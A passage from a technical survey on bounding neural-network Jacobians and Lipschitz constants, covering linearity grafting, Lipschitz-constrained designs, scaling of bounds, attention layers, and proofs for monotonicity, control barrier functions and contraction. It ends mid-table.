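Linearity grafting removes undecided neurons by replacing some ReLUs with lines γt + ω, with learned slope γ and intercept ω. A grafted neuron has derivative γ everywhere, so it needs no relaxation. Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 and grafted neurons that were often undecided but seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead graft the neurons that loosen the bounds most.

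They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its pre-activation range by its largest absolute weight into the selected neurons of the next layer, then taking the maximum over a sample of training images. They start from an adversarially trained network and work backward through its layers. In each layer before the last hidden one, they take the 15 percent with the highest scores from the 80 percent most often undecided, then fill the remaining places with the neurons undecided on the most images. Further adversarial training adjusts the network to the new lines. An optional "slope loss" pushes the remaining ReLUs toward being always on or always off.

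Grafting lines with slopes of at most 1 onto undecided neurons can increase the local Lipschitz constant, although Han and Kim state that it never does. For example, the function σ(x − 0.5) − σ(−x − 0.5) has constant 1 on [−1, 1]. Replacing its first ReLU with a line of slope 0.4, the starting value in their experiments, raises the constant to 1.4, because the line and the second ReLU are now both active for x < −0.5. Their proof divides the width of the output range by the width of the input range, but this ratio can be smaller than the steepest slope. For |x| on [−1, 1], the ratio is 1/2, while the Lipschitz constant is 1.

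In this example, grafting lowers the computed bound even though it raises the true constant. The derivative ranges of the two ReLUs allow a slope of 2 before grafting and 1.4 afterward, and the second bound is exact.

The main comparison uses CNN-B, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and pixel changes of up to 2/255. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the predicted class.

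| Training | Local constant, ∞-norm | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| Certified, with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 49.5% |
| Grafting, lowest-scoring neurons | 17.49 | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Grafting, highest-scoring neurons | 16.63 | 71.1% | 52.0% |

Han and Kim do not explain how they computed the constants, so these may not be sound bounds. The verified accuracies come from α,β-CROWN and do not depend on the constants. The choice of neurons makes little difference here, so most of the improvement over adversarial training must come from grafting itself and the rest of the training recipe, including the slope loss and the removal of small weights.

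The improvement came with a drop of 9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. On a network with 17 million parameters, the same recipe raised verified accuracy from 0.2 to 51.4 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.6 to 68.9 percent. On MNIST, it reached 81.8 percent verified accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent for the 2022 version of grafting.

Newer certified training methods, which include bounds on the worst-case loss in the training objective, still achieve higher verified accuracy than grafting. On CNN-B, two of them reached 57.0 and 58.3 percent verified accuracy, with about 71 percent ordinary accuracy, while grafting without the slope loss reached 51.6 percent verified accuracy. The two methods took about 184 minutes to train, compared with 39 for grafting without the slope loss.

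### Networks built with a known global constant

Another option is to design the network so that its global constant is known before training starts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of this work. Most designs keep the 2-norm of every layer at or below 1, so the product bound is also at most 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

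Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to impose orthogonality on the weights. The first adds a penalty to the loss, which pulls the weights toward orthogonality but doesn't enforce it exactly. The second computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, for instance with a matrix exponential. The third changes the optimizer so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

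Certification then takes one evaluation of the network. If the highest score exceeds the runner-up by m and the network has Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm, no input change smaller than m/(√2·L) can change the predicted class. The √2 appears because moving the score vector by a distance c can change the difference between two scores by up to √2·c. Local methods must compute a new bound for each input region, but they can also certify networks already trained without constraints.

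A tighter Lipschitz bound can't make a fragile network robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, has a score margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 image, but the margin disappears within a distance of about 0.07. That is an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance, so even a perfect local bound could not certify a radius above 0.07. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24. Its training also has to reward large margins, because even with a known constant, a tiny margin gives only a tiny certified radius.

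The review does not compare these designs with local Jacobian bounds. For a new classifier that must resist 2-norm changes, the case for these designs is stronger, because certification takes almost no extra computation and training directly enlarges the certified radius. Local bounds remain useful for existing networks and for the ∞-norm, where converting a 2-norm guarantee can shrink the certified radius by a factor of up to the square root of the number of input dimensions. They can also apply to standard attention layers, which have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

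Known constants can also be wrong in practice. Software often estimates a matrix's 2-norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. The same error can affect reduced weight matrices if software computes their norms this way. Gram iteration, which multiplies matrices instead of vectors, avoids this error because it approaches the norm from above. Rounding errors are a separate risk, and Brau and colleagues warn that some recent designs use low-precision arithmetic in training to maintain the constraint with less computation.

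## How tightness and running time change with network size

The widest comparison of these methods is by Shi and colleagues (2022) and covers networks with a few dozen to more than 90,000 hidden neurons. All the constants are in the ∞-norm, and the RecurJac and linear-method figures were computed without branch and bound unless noted.

### Width and depth

The smallest networks classify synthetic data with 16 inputs, and the region is a ball of radius 0.1. Width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Running times are in brackets.

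| Network | Exact constant | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 32 | 12.13 (16 s) | 24.31 | 12.38 (17 s) | 12.28 (7 s) |
| 3 layers, width 64 | none after 1,000 s | 33.02 | 20.25 (17 s) | 17.45 (6 s) |
| 3 layers, width 128 | none after 1,000 s | 49.39 | 47.23 (17 s) | 35.66 (7 s) |
| Depth 2, width 32 | 15.42 (7 s) | 29.25 | 15.45 (17 s) | 16.00 (2 s) |
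| Depth 4, width 32 | 12.32 (382 s) | 36.99 | 13.95 (24 s) | 13.24 (9 s) |
| Depth 8, width 32 | none after 1,000 s | 180.87 | 195.16 (42 s) | 35.64 (22 s) |

A bound can rise because the true constant rises or because the method gets looser. Branch and bound helps separate these causes because its tighter bounds limit how large the true constant can be. At width 64 the constant lies between 15.71 and 16.30, and at width 128 it is at most 28.69. The linear method's bound is therefore 1 percent too high at width 32, between 7 and 11 percent too high at width 64, and at least 24 percent too high at width 128. RecurJac's bound is 2 percent, 24 to 29 percent, and at least 65 percent too high at the same widths. Most of the increase in the linear method's bound may therefore come from the networks themselves, which get steeper as they widen.

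RecurJac's bound loosens much more with depth than the linear method's. At depth 4, RecurJac's bound is 13 percent above the true constant and the linear method's is 7 percent above. At depth 8, branch and bound shows that the true constant is at most 30.32, so RecurJac's bound is at least 6.4 times the true constant and the linear method's is at least 18 percent above it.

RecurJac's 195.16 is even larger than the reported product bound. Like the one in the radius experiment, this product bound probably comes from 2-norms.

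The more precise methods run out of time first as networks grow. When the exact search of Jordan and Dimakis stops early, its upper bound is 457 at width 128 and 18,938 at depth 8, both far above the product bound. LipSDP, the global semidefinite program, takes 11 seconds at width 32 and 103 seconds at width 64, but returns nothing within 1,000 seconds at width 128. At depth 8 it takes half an hour and gives a bound of 49.00 after conversion to the ∞-norm.

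The linear method's advantage over the product bound also shrinks as small convolutional networks get wider. With 4 filters per layer, the linear method's bound is 4.69 and the product bound is 24.38, which is 5.2 times as large. With 16 filters per layer, the bounds are 30.28 and 51.68, a ratio of 1.7.

### Why the bounds loosen

The looseness starts with the pre-activation bounds. A layer with n inputs whose weights all have size 1/√n and random signs leaves the Euclidean length of a vector unchanged on average. But interval arithmetic adds up the widths of all n input intervals, each multiplied by 1/√n. If the input intervals are equally wide, each output interval is √n times as wide as an input interval, which is a factor of 5.7 for 32 inputs and 11.3 for 128.

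Linear bounds widen more slowly, but each undecided neuron still leaves a gap between its upper and lower lines. That gap widens the next layer's bounds, so more neurons there are undecided.

The chain rule multiplies the resulting errors. The expression from the max-pooling formula, σ(x) − σ(−x), equals x and so has slope 1, but bounding the derivative of each term separately on [−1, 1] allows a slope of 2. For a network made of m copies in a row, Fast-Lip, RecurJac and the linear method all return 2ᵐ (1,024 for ten copies) instead of 1. Trained networks are not built this way, but any error factor that recurs in each layer compounds in the same way.

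### Image classifiers

Shi and colleagues also bounded convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The bounds are averages over 100 test images. The neuron counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Product bound | RecurJac | Linear method | Time, linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 8,972 | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
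| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 54,144 | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 94,208 | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 41,216 | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 43,776 | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The linear method's bound is tighter than RecurJac's, and the gap widens with depth, from a factor of 4 to 12 on CIFAR-10 and from 5 to 28 on TinyImageNet. But adding two convolutional layers still multiplies the linear method's bound by 56 on CIFAR-10 and by 5.5 on TinyImageNet.

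The layer sizes probably explain part of that difference. In the TinyImageNet networks, each filter moves two pixels at a time, which shrinks the image at every layer, so the two extra layers add only 2,560 neurons, compared with about 40,000 on CIFAR-10. The weights matter too, since the product bound also grows more on CIFAR-10, and it doesn't depend on the number of undecided neurons.

No exact Lipschitz constants are available for these networks, so it is unknown how far the bound of 1.05 million exceeds the true value. The low bounds on TinyImageNet show that a harder dataset with larger images does not necessarily give a larger bound.

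### Running time and memory

For a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons, RecurJac and the linear method both take on the order of m²n³ multiplications per output. Computing the linear pre-activation bounds adds about the same number, but only once for all outputs.

The measured times on small networks do not follow this formula. The linear method takes about 7 seconds from width 32 to width 128, even though n³ grows 64-fold. Matrices this small leave most of a graphics card idle, so the time depends mainly on the number of steps. That number grows with depth, and the time rises from 2 seconds at depth 2 to 9 at depth 4 and 22 at depth 8.

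Most of RecurJac's 17 seconds on the synthetic networks is probably start-up time, because each run bounds a single input. On a 3-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, RecurJac takes an average of 0.22 seconds per image over 100 images, compared with 5 seconds for the linear method. RecurJac's bound is looser (1,091 versus 688), but it is still a reasonable choice for very small networks when speed matters.

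On convolutional networks, the order of running times reverses. The original RecurJac code takes 115 seconds per image on the MNIST network in the table, compared with 8 seconds for the linear method, and it cannot handle the larger networks. Shi and colleagues got the RecurJac figures for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by using RecurJac's looser relaxation in their own program.

Memory is the main obstacle for the original code, which needs every convolution written out as a full matrix. The second convolutional layer of the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network connects 28,800 neurons to 25,088 others but has only 9,216 different weights. Its full matrix has 723 million entries, nearly all of them zero, and takes 2.9 gigabytes in single precision.

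Linear bound propagation can run into the same problem. Bounding all 25,088 pre-activations at once requires a row of coefficients for each, with one coefficient for every neuron in the previous layer. Storing only the nonzero coefficients works well while each neuron depends on a small patch of the image. Bounding the neurons in batches also saves memory but takes longer.

Running time also depends on the number of classes, because each output has its own row of the Jacobian. The 4-layer TinyImageNet network has fewer neurons than the CIFAR-10 one but takes more than eight times as long, probably because it has 200 outputs instead of 10.

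### What a bound of 18,638 certifies

On the 4-layer CIFAR-10 network, the linear method's bound is 92 times smaller than the product bound. To illustrate the difference, suppose the network scores the correct class 10 points above the runner-up, making it about 22,000 times as probable. This is a comfortable margin, close to the 10.2 in the previous section's ResNet-56 example.

If no pixel changes by more than δ, each score moves by at most 18,638δ. The correct score can fall while the other rises, so the margin shrinks by at most twice that. The certified radius is

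10 / (2 × 18,638) ≈ 0.00027.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The certificate covers a fifteenth of one step, so it doesn't apply to any 8-bit image that differs from the original. Certifying a single step would require a margin of more than 146, or more than 8,200 for the 6-layer network.

Bounding the difference between the two scores directly would help somewhat, because that bound can be lower than twice the bound on each score. However, it would have to be about 15 times lower to certify one brightness step. The small certificate also does not show that the network is fragile, because a loose bound could produce it even if the network's scores change slowly.

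### Deeper networks and other norms

Shi and colleagues write that computing these bounds is still infeasible for residual networks with tens of convolutional layers trained on full-size ImageNet photographs. Each block in a residual network has a skip connection, which adds the block's input x to its result φ(x). Skip connections pose no problem for linear bounds, since addition is linear, but the depth of these networks does.

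Bounding each residual block separately and multiplying the results gives a bound that can grow exponentially with depth. Luo and colleagues give the standard bound for one block, x + φ(x), as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ. If φ has Lipschitz constant 1 in each of 50 blocks, the product is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With a constant of 0.1, the product is still about 117.

Shi and colleagues name norms other than the ∞-norm as a second limitation. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron separately, which suits the ∞-norm, and they expect much looser results in the 2-norm.

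Later work bounds deeper networks in the 2-norm, but not large image classifiers. The semidefinite method of Xu and Sivaranjani reaches 70 layers because its running time grows only in proportion to depth. But those networks are narrow and have random weights, and the method does not yet cover convolutional or residual networks. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive closed-form bounds that suit large networks because they need no semidefinite solver, but these bounds are global and do not use the input region.

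### Why attention needs a bounded region

Transformers raise a different problem, because their central operation has no finite global constant. A self-attention layer takes a sequence of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, called tokens, and returns for each token i a weighted average,

fᵢ = V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ.

The softmax function computes the weights Pᵢⱼ from the scores xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ. It exponentiates the scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so each token's weights are positive and add up to 1. V and A are matrices built from the layer's trained weights.

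A case with two tokens, each a single number, and V = A = 1 shows how the slope grows. Let x₁ = 0 and x₂ = R. Both scores of the first token are then zero, so it gives weight 1/2 to each token. Raising x₁ slightly shifts weight toward x₂ at the rate R/4, and the two tokens are R apart, so the shift raises the average at the rate R²/4. Together with the direct effect of x₁ on the average, the derivative of f₁ with respect to x₁ is

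1/2 + R²/4.

This is 25.5 at R = 10 and has no upper limit as R grows, because attention multiplies its inputs with each other. A ReLU network keeps the same slope far from the origin.

### Sound bounds for one attention layer

If no token is longer than R, a finite bound exists. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head in the 2-norm is then at most

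√3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^½.

The bound grows with R² and with the square root of the sequence length. Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The bound for masked attention has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. The Lipschitz constant of a layer with several heads is at most the sum of the heads' constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

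Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, lower the bound for unmasked attention to

‖V‖ √n (1 + 2R²‖A‖).

For the two-token example at R = 10, the first formula gives a bound of 520 and the second gives 284. A typical token entering an attention layer of the language model BERT has length 15.5. For 100 tokens of at most that length, with ‖V‖ = ‖A‖ = 1, the formulas give about 8,300 and 4,800.

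Castin and colleagues prove that the slope does grow as √n at some inputs, for any realistic sequence length n, and they construct such inputs for BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the slope grew more slowly in most of their experiments, roughly as n^¼. They measured those slopes with the power method and only at single inputs, so the measurements do not bound the Lipschitz constant over any region.

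Both formulas depend on the region only through R, so a tiny ball around one sentence gets almost the same bound as the set of all sequences with tokens of that length. The bounds for ReLU networks, by contrast, tighten as the ball shrinks.

### Using the attention weights

A bound that depends on the particular input can be much lower. Yudin and colleagues show that at an input X, whose rows are the tokens, the norm of one head's Jacobian is at most

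‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖Mᵢ‖),

where Mᵢ is the Jacobian of the softmax for token i. If p is the largest attention weight of that token and q the second largest, the norm of Mᵢ is at most p(1 − p + q). This is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally, 0.04 when one token gets 98 percent and another the rest, and 0.01 when 100 tokens share it equally. Attention is thus least sensitive when it is either concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many.

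In ViT-L, a large image transformer, the formula for Mᵢ overestimated the true norm by 3.5 percent on average, while an earlier formula overestimated it by 85 percent. In a test on 5,000 photographs, the new bound for the whole head was also lower than earlier ones across all heads and layers.

However, it holds only at X itself. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity extends it to a neighbourhood, but they give no radius, and Luo and colleagues list it as a Lipschitz bound without naming a region. A sound version for a 2-norm ball of radius δ needs an upper limit on each factor over the whole ball. The norm of X grows by at most δ, the norm of P never exceeds √n, and that of Mᵢ never exceeds 1/2, which gives

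‖V‖ (√n + (‖X‖ + δ)²‖A‖).

This is sound but discards the attention weights, which made the original bound tight. Keeping them would require bounds on every attention weight over the ball, much as the methods for ReLU networks need bounds on pre-activations. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) computes certified bounds on attention's outputs over a set of inputs, but not on the Jacobian.

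### Whole transformers

Between its attention layers, a transformer has feedforward layers, skip connections and normalization, which rescales each token to a roughly fixed length. This helps by keeping R finite however large the model's input is. But rescaling a very short token to that length magnifies any change in it, so normalization has a large derivative near zero.

The product of per-layer bounds quickly becomes too large to be useful as the number of layers grows. BERT has 12 attention layers. If each had the bound of 4,800 above, the skip connections would add 1 to each factor and the product would be about 10⁴⁴, even without counting the feedforward layers and normalization.

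One option is to change the model. Brau and colleagues describe versions of attention that replace the dot product with either a scaled cosine similarity or a squared distance, though the bound for the squared-distance version worsens with sequence length. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) instead controls the weights during training and composes a bound through every skip connection. Its attention block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if all of its inputs have norm 1, but this bound doesn't hold for inputs with larger norms. Neither approach gives a bound for an already trained standard transformer.

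*BlockCert* (2025) certifies local 2-norm constants for selected feedforward sublayers of TinyLlama, a small open language model. Its computer-checked theorem combines the constants of all blocks into a bound for the whole model, but for real transformers *BlockCert* has to assume the Lipschitz property that the theorem requires. The sound results so far cover some feedforward parts and single attention layers with bounded tokens. None of these works proves a local Lipschitz constant small enough to certify the answers of a complete, ordinarily trained transformer.

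## What Jacobian bounds are used to prove

Proving a safe radius for a classifier requires only a bound on the Jacobian's norm. Other proofs require bounds on its individual entries, including their signs, and this information can't be recovered from a Lipschitz constant.

### Outputs that rise with an input

If the lower bound on a Jacobian entry is positive over the region, the output rises with that input everywhere in the region. For the example network at radius 1, the linear method gives [1, 3] for the first entry and [−4, 0] for the second, so the output rises with x₁ at a rate of at least 1 and never rises as x₂ grows. Fast-Lip's range for the first entry, [0, 4], proves only that the output never falls as x₁ grows.

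Knowing the signs of the partial derivatives also gives the exact range of the output. Here the smallest output must be at (−1, 1) and the largest at (1, −1), so evaluating the network at these two points gives the range [1, 7], compared with [1, 9] from interval arithmetic.

Shi and colleagues tested for this property, called monotonicity, on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. Their network had 4 layers, with 512 neurons in each hidden layer. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary between its smallest and largest values in the dataset and held the others fixed. They bounded the derivative of the high-income score with respect to that feature. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the score always rises.

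| Feature | RecurJac | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a falling score for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the low percentages could also come from loose bounds. For age, RecurJac failed to prove a rising score for at least 8 people who have one. In the remaining cases, finding two values of a feature between which the score falls would show that the score does not always rise.

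Each proof covers one person, with every other feature fixed. A proof for all people at once would need a region where all the features vary, which would loosen the bounds. A higher score also doesn't guarantee a higher predicted probability. If the network has a second score for low income, that score could rise faster and lower the probability of a high income. Applying the bounds to the difference between the two scores would rule this out.

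### Regions without stationary points

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, such as a smooth local minimum or a saddle point. If the bounds on at least one Jacobian entry exclude zero throughout a region, the region contains no stationary point. The bounds also rule out minima at kinks, such as the minimum of |x| at zero, because they cover the weighted averages in the Clarke Jacobian. The network's largest and smallest outputs over the region therefore lie on the region's boundary.

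Zhang and colleagues used RecurJac to find how far such regions extend around images of the digit 1. They trained leaky ReLU networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and 20 neurons per hidden layer, all more than 96 percent accurate. For 500 images, they bounded the gradient of the score for "1" and recorded the largest radius at which at least one entry of the gradient could not be zero.

The 2-layer network had no stationary point anywhere, so its radius was infinite. Its leaky ReLUs had slope 0.3 for negative inputs, which kept every activation derivative between 0.3 and 1. With one hidden layer, each pixel's Jacobian entry is a sum over 20 neurons. The entry keeps its sign everywhere if, before multiplying by the derivatives, the terms of one sign exceed 3.3 times those of the other in total magnitude. One such pixel out of 784 is enough to rule out a stationary point. With ordinary ReLUs,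 every entry's range would include zero once every neuron could be either active or inactive.

The average radius fell steadily as the networks got deeper. In a 10-layer network, the product of the nine activation derivatives along a path can be anywhere between 0.00002 and 1, which makes it much harder to prove that a Jacobian entry keeps its sign. Zhang and colleagues take the shrinking radius as evidence that the smallest successful attack is harder to find in deeper networks. However, RecurJac's bounds also loosen with depth, which could explain part of the decline.

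### Why control problems suit Jacobian bounds

Networks that control machines often have few inputs, such as positions, angles and speeds, so a program can cut the input region into thousands of small pieces and bound the Jacobian tightly on each. The properties engineers want to prove also involve derivatives directly, because differential equations describe how the machine moves.

A common form of these equations is

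ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state of the system, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input, such as the force from a motor. The function f describes how the state changes without control, and g describes the effect of the control.

A control barrier function B proves that a controller can keep the system safe. It gives every state a number, which must be negative for every unsafe state. For every state with B(x) ≥ 0, some allowed control u must satisfy

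∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B and α is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. B may fall while it is large, but where it reaches zero, some control must stop it from falling further. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 can then stay there, and so never has to enter an unsafe state.

Engineers can train a neural network to serve as B. Training checks the condition only at sampled states, so a proof needs bounds on the network's gradient over whole regions.

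Suppose that the example network is B and that the state moves with velocity (2, x₂), without any control. (The usual definition requires a smooth B, but the kinks do not affect the calculation.) Write J₁ and J₂ for the entries of the Jacobian. B then changes at the rate

2J₁ + J₂x₂.

At radius 1, J₁ lies in [1, 3], J₂ in [−4, 0] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of 2 − 4 = −2, which leaves open whether B can fall. Cutting the box at x₂ = 0 settles the question:

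- Where x₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron of layer 2 is always off, so J₁ is at least 1 and J₂ at least −1. The rate is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- Where x₂ ≤ 0, neither J₂ nor x₂ is ever positive, so their product is never negative. The rate is at least 2.

B therefore rises throughout the box. The cut helps because it narrows the range of x₂ and also fixes a neuron.

### Linear bounds for barrier functions

Earlier verifiers often passed the barrier condition to a solver that searches for a state violating it, which limited the size of the networks they could verify. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces this search with linear bounds on the gradient.

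The methods for Lipschitz constants described earlier bound each activation derivative between two constants. Vertovec and colleagues instead bound the derivative between two lines that depend on the neuron's pre-activation. For tanh, both lines are parallel to the chord between the endpoints of the derivative's curve, and one touches the curve from above and the other from below.

The lines tighten the earlier bound of 2 on the slope of tanh(x + 1) + tanh(x − 1) over [−1, 1]. Upper lines for the two derivatives are

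0.59 − 0.46x and 0.59 + 0.46x.

The terms in x cancel, and the bound falls to about 1.18, close to the true maximum of 1.08. For an undecided ReLU, Vertovec and colleagues still use the constants 0 and 1, so this step helps only with smooth activations.

#### Bounding products

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of different layers, and Vertovec and colleagues keep these products linear with the McCormick bounds introduced earlier. For y in [a, b] and v in [c, e], the lower bounds follow because (y − a)(v − c) and (b − y)(e − v) are never negative:

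yv ≥ av + cy − ac and yv ≥ bv + ey − be.

The method starts with the last layer's derivative and multiplies in one earlier layer at a time, replacing each product with a weighted average of its bounds. Each entry of the resulting gradient lies between two linear functions of the state.

They then use McCormick bounds again to bound the product of the gradient and the system's velocity. They approximate the velocity linearly around the centre of the region and bound the approximation error. Adding a linear lower bound on αB gives a linear lower bound on the whole barrier condition.

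The weights of the two McCormick bounds can decide whether a proof succeeds. For the product J₂x₂ in the example, the bounds are

J₂x₂ ≥ −4x₂ − J₂ − 4 and J₂x₂ ≥ J₂.

With the second bound alone, B changes at a rate of at least 2J₁ + J₂. The linear method for Jacobians gives a lower limit of 0 for this sum, so B never falls and the box does not need to be cut. With equal weights, the lower limit is −2, no better than with interval arithmetic. Vertovec and colleagues use equal weights in their experiments for simplicity, but note that an optimizer could choose the weights.

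#### Splitting the state space

The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so the method only needs to check the corners. If the bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition on a simplex, the method cuts the simplex in two across its longest edge and repeats the check on each half. Vertovec and colleagues chose simplices over boxes because the barrier condition usually depends on several state variables at once, which makes it hard to choose a good direction for cutting a box.

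They tested the method on six systems with two to four state variables, including a drone avoiding an obstacle and a cart balancing a pole. All the networks used tanh. The table compares the method with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, on the same networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
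| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method verified the condition over the whole state space in all six cases. It was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the two networks that both methods could handle. Part of the speedup comes from running on a GPU, while dReal runs only on CPUs, as Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) point out in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

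The running time depends more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. The last network in the table has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the first, but took over 1,000 times as long. Most of the cuts are where B or the barrier condition is close to zero, because only tight bounds can determine the sign there.

Two of the published formulas are unsound as printed. The first is the linear lower bound for tanh when the pre-activation can have either sign. On [−0.1, 3], this bound reaches 2.97 at the right end, although tanh never exceeds 1. The second formula, for the effect of the best control, multiplies the lower limit on the control's effect by both the smallest and the largest control value, but a negative control value needs the upper limit. The reported proofs are valid only if the code uses correct versions of both formulas.

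### Contraction

A system is contracting if all its trajectories approach each other exponentially. If a planned path is a trajectory of a contracting system, the system returns to that path after a disturbance.

Take a system with its controller included, and let J(x) be the Jacobian of its velocity with respect to its state. If a small vector δ separates two nearby trajectories, it changes at the rate Jδ, and its squared length changes at the rate

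δᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δ.

The trajectories approach each other if all eigenvalues of J + Jᵀ are negative, where J is the system's Jacobian. A Lipschitz constant cannot prove that trajectories converge. For example, the systems ẋ = −x and ẋ = x both have Lipschitz constant 1, but trajectories converge in the first and separate in the second.

Some systems contract only under a different measure of distance. A metric M(x), which is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, replaces the squared length of δ with δᵀM(x)δ. Distances then shrink at a rate of at least c if

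MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. If one network is the controller and another produces M, this condition involves the Jacobians of both.

#### Interval Jacobians on a pendulum

In *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, Davydov (2025) encloses these Jacobians by multiplying intervals from the input to the output, as Fast-Lip can. The networks use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The derivative of softplus always increases, so its minimum and maximum over a pre-activation range are at the ends of that range.

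Combining the intervals gives a range for every entry of the condition's matrix. Davydov builds a matrix G from these ranges, using the upper limit for each diagonal entry and the largest absolute value for every other entry. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does any matrix A in the enclosure, because vᵀAv is at most |v|ᵀG|v| for every vector v. Here |v| is the vector of absolute values of v's entries.

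The test case is an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular speed. Davydov cut the region into 256 boxes and trained both networks until G had no positive eigenvalue on any box, starting with a tiny region and enlarging it after each success. After 20,000 passes, the proof covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright and speeds up to 5.33 radians per second. Davydov sets c = 0 in the derivation, which by itself proves only that distances never grow, since proving exponential convergence requires a positive c.

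Taking absolute values in G can make the test fail even when the matrix is known exactly. A 3 × 3 matrix filled with −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but changing its off-diagonal entries to 1 creates an eigenvalue of 1. Splitting the region into smaller boxes cannot fix this. The problem does not arise with two state variables, as in the pendulum experiment, because the eigenvalues of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix do not depend on the sign of its off-diagonal entry.

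#### A less repetitive formula

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, reduce the dependency problem by rewriting the condition. They write the metric as M = ΘᵀΘ, where a network produces Θ, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix to keep the eigenvalues of M positive. Without that addition, the matrix in the contraction condition is the sum of

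Θᵀ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI))

and its transpose. Harapanahalli and colleagues bound this asymmetric matrix instead of the full sum. Θ appears fewer times in it, and the terms inside the bracket can partly cancel before the last multiplication.

They illustrate the gain with scalars in place of matrices. Let Θ lie in [0.5, 1], Θ̇ in [−2, −1.5] and J in [−1, 1], with c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives [−5.75, 1.5], which does not prove contraction. Twice the new expression equals the original formula, but interval arithmetic on it gives [−5, 0], which is the exact range and proves contraction.

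They also replace Davydov's eigenvalue test with an exact one. Let C contain the midpoints of the enclosure's intervals and R their half-widths. For any matrix A in the enclosure and any vector v, vᵀAv is at most vᵀCv + |v|ᵀR|v|. Once the signs of v's entries are fixed, this bound equals vᵀBv for a single matrix B in the enclosure. Checking one such matrix for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, where n is the number of state variables, therefore finds the worst case in the enclosure. For n = 10, this takes 1,024 checks, while checking every combination of interval endpoints would take more than 10³⁰.

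#### A quadrotor with ten state variables

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor drone, whose state consists of three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. They used CROWN-style linear bound propagation instead of plain intervals, and trained the networks directly on the resulting bounds. Training therefore favours networks that both control the drone well and are easy to bound.

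| | Pendulum (Davydov) | Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
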